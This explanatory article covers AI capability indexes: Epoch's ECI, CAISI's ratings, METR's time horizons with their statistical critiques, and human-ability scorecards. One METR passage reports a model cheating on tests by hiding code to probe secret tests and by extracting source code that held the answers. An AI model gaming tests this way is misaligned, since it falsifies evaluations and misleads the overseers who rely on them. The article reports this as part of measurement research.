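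The slopes also affect how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, whereas the ECI's weights follow from the fit. If all benchmarks are equally noisy, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimate grows roughly with the square of its slope, so ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI near 145. Scores close to 0% or 100% have little influence. A benchmark's weight therefore depends on how well it separates models, not on how useful the tested skill is.

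### The 2025 version

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

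As in any item response model, the scores do not determine the scale's zero point. They do not determine its unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this raw scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

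To check the fit, the researchers repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is good for a method that uses only one number to describe each model. But a straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100% predicted the missing scores equally well, so the data do not show that the S-shaped curve is the right one.

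Some of the errors varied by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images, which fits the "Claudiness" that Burnham found in much the same data.

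The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 raw units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), although progress seems to have sped up in 2024. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the published scale. When Ho and colleagues refitted the data 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period matters more, since including the few scores available from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

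In that longer series, GPT-5 is about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, while GPT-4 is only 0.6 above GPT-3. Yet many people were less impressed by the step to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement gradually. Another possible explanation they give is that the GPT-3 estimate, which comes from very few scores, is wrong.

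### Better algorithms or more computing power

A long series of capability scores also makes it possible to ask how much of the progress came from better training methods. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k · log(F) + b

where F is the computation used to train the model, k is the gain from additional computation, and b is the quality of the training method. The logarithm is the natural one. A better method raises b, so a developer can reach the same capability with less computation.

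They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models shared a training method and differed in computation, so differences in capability should reflect computation alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

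exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

per year. The answer changes a great deal with the generation used to estimate k:

| Generation | k | Yearly reduction in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The full range is from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress in methods. It is so wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent and each generation provided only four models for estimating it. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

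Other approaches did not narrow the range. Estimating k from all models with known training computation gave a reduction of 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because newer models usually have both more computation and better methods, and the calculation counts some of the gains from methods as gains from computation. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and got figures from 2 to 400 times a year. Such comparisons can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Treating that fivefold reduction as a monthly rate would imply an improvement of over 200 million times a year.

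### The present version

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the data to work out how plausible each combination of values is. A model's ECI is the mean of its plausible values, and the 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Because each combination contains a value for every model, one can find the probability that model A is more capable than model B by counting how often A's value is higher.

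The new statistical model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a given deviation from the expected score changes an AI model's estimated capability less on a noisy benchmark than on a precise one. If scores on a benchmark typically deviate by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, Epoch AI's formula gives a typical deviation of 6 points when the expected score is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%.

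Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 itself and takes scores for another 32 from other organisations' leaderboards. Scores for the remaining 14, mostly older tests, come from developers' own reports. METR's time horizon is among the 59, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is not fully independent of it.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores to correct for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four answer options, 25% counts as zero, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a raw score of 30% there becomes 50%.

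If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, only the highest counts. The index therefore reflects each model's best performance, regardless of the cost of running it. Taking the best of several noisy results also slightly favours models that people have tested more often. A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Once it qualifies, its scores outside that range count too.

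Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two models have no credible interval. The other intervals show the uncertainty in a model's position relative to these two, so they tend to be wider for models far from both.

### Scores of the leading models

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, 174. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 in September. Epoch AI published the values below for earlier models, using data from 1 September 2026. It calculated the intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data, the method it used before adopting a Bayesian one.

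| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
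| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The top three clearly lead GPT-5, but their order is uncertain because less than one point separates them and each interval is about six points wide.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead, which is just inside the interval. The comparison is approximate because the trend is based on scores calculated with the older method.

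An ECI score has no meaning on its own, and neither does the ratio between two scores, such as 174 to 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the index as an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though this is disputed. To make the scores more concrete, Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI score into an expected score on that benchmark. A model's published ECI can shift slightly even when its own results have not changed, because new data on other models alter the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks.

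### One number for uneven models

Ho and colleagues knew when they built the index that one number cannot fully describe a model. They chose a single number as the simplest version to try first, and defend it by how well it predicts test scores. The strong general factor in AI test results also supports this choice, at least for the models and tests that researchers have studied. But Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its field. A model's speed and price do not affect its ECI.

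Epoch AI responds to this mainly by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 166 overall, which means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall ECI of 170. To get a score for a field, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. When a score is based on only two benchmarks, noise in one of them can affect it a great deal.

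### Dependence on the chosen benchmarks

The index measures only the abilities that its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues think their selection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and is far from covering all economically useful work. Randomly leaving out benchmarks changed the estimated trend very little, but this check used only the original 38, so it cannot show what the whole collection lacks. The code is public, so anyone can refit the index to a different set of benchmarks, as long as they have enough models in common to link them.

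Developers may also train for popular benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score with ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 raw units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Independent leaderboards make it less of a problem that developers publish only their best results, but they do not help if a model has trained on questions similar to those in the benchmark. Epoch AI now sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models.

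The difficulty of a new, very hard benchmark is also uncertain until some models score well on it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is about 169 if its slope is 0.21 and about 199 if its slope is 0.08, and low scores alone give little evidence of which is right. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks, and they give these estimates wide error bars. The rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% keeps poorly measured models out of the index, but there is no matching rule for benchmarks.

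Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, as it would in a plain average. Several of the 59 benchmarks are closely related, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or the two sets of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI prevents one kind of double counting by dropping a model's score on the old version of FrontierMath if the model also has a score on the new version. Ho and colleagues recommend fitting the index to answers on individual questions, which would solve the problem more fully, but only averages are available for many benchmarks.

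### A version with four abilities

Human results are the clearest example of where a single scale fails. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Many models have done well on GPQA Diamond but poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single order of difficulty can be right for both people and models.

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities and added human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the usual curve applies to the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer), and older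 question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

The best models outscored every human group on science tests. On GPQA Diamond, the top model scored 95%, experts in the relevant field 81%, and educated generalists 22%, slightly worse than blind guessing. But these tests mostly measure broad recall, which is only part of what a scientist needs. In agentic work, the best models were about level with skilled generalists. In abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. This last comparison is probably out of date, because the data ended before GPT-6 Astra, which nearly solved the newest version of ARC in September.

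The human comparisons are also fragile. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor in the same family. Even then, only six of ten runs agreed on where the human groups belong. In the other four, the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles and close to overtaking every human group at agentic work. Describing ability with several numbers requires far more data than describing it with one, and hardly anyone has collected comparable results from people.

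### Anthropic's internal version

A developer can also use the method to track its own progress. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests). The method suits this purpose because it can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks and shows which tests have become too easy.

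The internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to a companion page, *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal and external data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In the three-model example, this would be like connecting the hard test to the others through a single unreliable score. An error in that score would shift all the estimates on the other side of the link. Outsiders also cannot refit the index without the private results.

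### The American testing centre's version

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory in its original form, on individual questions. In its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) applied it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each question has its own difficulty, but all have the same slope. CAISI gives each of five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equal weight, regardless of how many benchmarks it has, and weights the benchmarks within a field equally.

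CAISI reports capability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

| Model | CAISI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ±28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ±27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ±28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ±46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. It should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

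DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In mathematics, where nearly all the scores were above 90%, DeepSeek was close to the leaders. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse.

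Epoch AI's index supports the same conclusion, with scores of 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the overall capability of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, near that of GPT-5.2, and their ECI scores are also close, at 152.0 and 153.3. The two indexes share some benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, so they are not fully independent. But CAISI ran the tests itself with controlled budgets and software, and it weights the benchmarks differently, so the estimates do not seem to depend much on the test setup or the weighting.

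Question-level data do not help when there are too few tests. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI had results from only one cybersecurity benchmark, whose 41 tasks all involved writing programs that exploit software flaws. CAISI's estimate of the model's cyber capability had a wider confidence interval than its estimates for other models. The interval reflects the small number of tasks, but it cannot show how the model would do in other areas of cybersecurity.

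## METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reports capability in hours and minutes of human working time, which are easier to interpret than a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the usual 50% chance of success, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has one of just over five hours.

### Timing people, then testing the AI

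METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

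*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the AI the same instructions, along with software tools for doing the work, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated, and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

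The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the same item response curve as before, except that METR fixes difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates it from the AI systems' results.

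Suppose an AI attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths:

| Length of task | Tasks solved | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 of 10 | 8% |

The best-fitting curve has a slope of 0.6 and crosses 50% at 64 minutes, so the AI's time horizon is 64 minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at 13 minutes, which is the 80% horizon, so the AI is fairly dependable only on tasks about a fifth as long.

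The two horizons are not independent estimates, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks also affect its shape at the short end. If the AI in the example solved three of the longest tasks instead of one, and did exactly as well as before on the rest, the best-fitting curve would be flatter, which would raise the 50% horizon to 91 minutes but lower the 80% horizon from 13 minutes to 10.

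An AI's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when it put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty for a given AI therefore depends on things other than its length.

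The logistic curve is also a convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially as the time humans need increases. The two curves ranked the AI models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the family of tasks and on which humans set the baseline.

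### From seven months to four

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued, it would more than triple each year.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or an AI could easily cheat. The new version moved many of the estimates:

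| Model | Original version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% faster growth. For models released since 2024, the doubling time dropped from 109 days to 89. The trend from 2019 onwards still had a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, although METR had not retested its three oldest models.

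None of these models had changed. METR also switched testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. This fits Costa's finding that one doubling on the original version corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the task set, and anyone who quotes it should give the version and the starting year.

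### A shortage of long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The rest rely on estimates. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement did not last, because models improved faster than METR could add tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter to February, already describes the new set as nearly saturated. A benchmark scored in hours saturates just like one scored in percentages. When a model solves most of the long tasks, its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in a few results can move that point by many hours.

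Claude Opus 4.6 reached this range in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, which is apparently the corrected value. METR first published an estimate on 20 February, and on 3 March it fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less, so the February figure for Opus 4.6 may have been as high as 15 hours.

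Cotra had forecast that the best model would have a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 made this forecast look far too low. Cotra points out that of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. This supports the conclusion that Opus 4.6 can often do a full day's programming, but the sample is too small to reliably distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 20.

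On 8 May METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in the set take a person about 30 hours, so a horizon above 16 hours depends on the few tasks near the top of the range.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these runs. Counting a cheating run as a failure may make the horizon too short,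 since the model might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success means the horizon partly measures skill at cheating.

By September, METR was relying on other evidence. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task with a written report and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

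### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results from a wider set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The appendices cover the estimation of task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizon and a separate modelling method called MCI.

The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of the year.

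A doubling time of 3.6 months means the time horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. That is about 110 days, which is between the version 1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it does not by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

METR also tested models on work whose answers no program can check. This matters for forecasts because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Such training has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research question to pursue, where the result may take months to appear.

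In one test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Both can be true only if the bar was lower than real usefulness. Models improved at designing evaluations during the year but were still much weaker at it than at programming.

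These tests have no long series of results like the time horizon's. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they may disagree, so each test yields few results. METR can therefore measure AI research well only where models are strongest.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

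METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the public data for version 1.1, which has 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, common to all the systems:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

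The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and α is the system's ability. The data determine the shape of f, except that f can't fall as tasks get longer. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

The curve of difficulty for AI systems against task length was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a typical 3-minute one. A system that can just about manage 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to manage 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

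Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch was an accident of the fit by repeatedly leaving out about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the missing results. Their curves had lower average errors than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original confidence interval. The finding thus mainly changes the estimates for models around GPT-4 and its immediate successors, and today's best models are far above the flat stretch.

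A more elaborate version of the analysis gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time only partly predicts. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of a task. When a system tried the same task several times, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have done so in only about 60%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six tasks, and METR can't make up for its shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

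The abilities this version estimated, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than its own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to show the systems' general ability on this set of tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian think it is legitimate to plot ability, but that it should not then be called a time horizon. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

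Their result matters more for very long tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rose little between a week and a month of human work, a small gain in ability would raise a model's horizon from a week to a month, and the chart would show explosive growth. If it rose steeply, steady improvement in ability would look like a halt. To tell these cases apart, METR needs enough long tasks to estimate the shape of f beyond 30 hours.

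In some fields, human time hardly predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which human time correlated only weakly with AI success on questions about videos, and a study with a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Length is only one of the things that can make a task hard, and it happens to predict difficulty well for METR's software tasks.

### How far errors in the human times matter

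The fitted curve treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable.

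Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter more, for example if METR's contractors are unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. If the published horizon were five hours, the true one could then be anything from about two hours to more than eleven.

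The doubling time is stable because such an error affects all models alike. Suppose a horizon rises from one hour to two in four months. If all human times should be 2.3 times as long, the horizon rises from 2.3 hours to 4.6, still in four months. For the same reason, forecasts based on the trend are not very sensitive to errors in the level. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date of any milestone by about 23 months at the original pace and by 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

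Some likely errors make the horizons too low and others make them too high. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only. Counting failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people than they seem from the successful times. But METR believes its human times are too long compared with those of experts in their own jobs, who already know the project. Correcting for this would lower the horizons.

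An error that grows with task length would be worse, since it would change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible trends to the version 1.1 data. All four match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A time horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 400 hours in a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, but to only about 130 hours if it doubled every seven months. The same analysis concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which would make them much less trustworthy than the 50% horizons.

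### What a time horizon does not tell

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long the AI took or what it cost. The most common misreading is that a two-hour horizon means an AI can work on its own for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

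METR also warns against adding up the lengths of small tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another, as when an engineer repairs a complex system and each repair reveals a new fault.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day of anyone's job either. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the company's software and history might finish the same task in far less time. Real work also tends to be messier than the test tasks, with unclear goals and other people to consult. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. A program can pass every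 automatic check but still be too badly written for a colleague to accept.

METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, though many users would want more than a 50% chance of success. Measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could make the result invalid. If one task in 50 has a broken scoring program, even a perfect AI would score only 98%.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in the AI publication Transformer doubts that the similar growth is independent evidence, because many of the human completion times in those fields are also guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and developers train their models for all of these benchmarks. Such shared errors could produce similar trends in every field.

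Evidence from inside the AI companies also suggests that METR's time horizons do not carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that its employees assigned them than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the horizons one would expect from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

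Part of that gap may come from the method. The expected horizons were extrapolated using Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and 80% horizons are the less reliable kind. But the human timings alone could explain only a factor of about two, and the gap is a factor of 33. Someone who wants to know what a model can do in a particular company would learn more from testing it on a few dozen of that company's own tasks than from METR's chart.

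## Scorecards built on human abilities

The only human data METR uses is the time people need for a task. Three other schemes take their list of abilities from research on the human mind. They come from a large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, from Google DeepMind, and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs the PISA school tests. All three groups want an ability profile, a set of separate scores for different abilities, that readers can compare with people's abilities.

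### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list of human mental abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises its three levels. The top level is Spearman's general factor, g. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems), knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind some examples), which is part of fluid reasoning.

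The levels come from factor analysis. If people who are good at recalling lists of words also recall stories better than their general ability (g) would predict, psychologists attribute the link to a broad memory ability. The theory draws on over a century of such studies. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it at least implicitly, though some psychologists dispute parts of it.

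### A definition of AGI with a pass mark

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that often means little more than "very capable AI". Under this definition, an AGI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper divides these abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined Carroll's theory with Cattell and Horn's, is a co-author.

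The ten domains differ from McGrew's list of broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and movement because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and motors. They combine general and specialist knowledge into one domain, but split McGrew's single ability for long-term memory into two domains, storage and retrieval. These choices affect the total score. If storage and retrieval were one domain, and all nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

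Each domain consists of narrower abilities with a fixed number of points, and many of these have a pass mark:

- For common sense (2 points), a model must exceed 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, and 80% on a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. There is no partial credit, and the model may not search the internet.
- For science (2 points), it must get the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which pupils take for university credit. One subject out of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1 point, and two or three earn 2.
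- For writing (3 points), 4 out of 6 on the essay section of an American graduate admissions test is enough.
- For popular culture (1 point), one sample task is to listen to the start of "White Christmas" and supply the next word.

Pass marks make the score easy to understand, but also coarse. A model that passes the moral test gains two points if it improves from 84% to 86% on PIQA, but no more if it then reaches 99%. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so no later model can score higher in that domain, even if it is much better at it.

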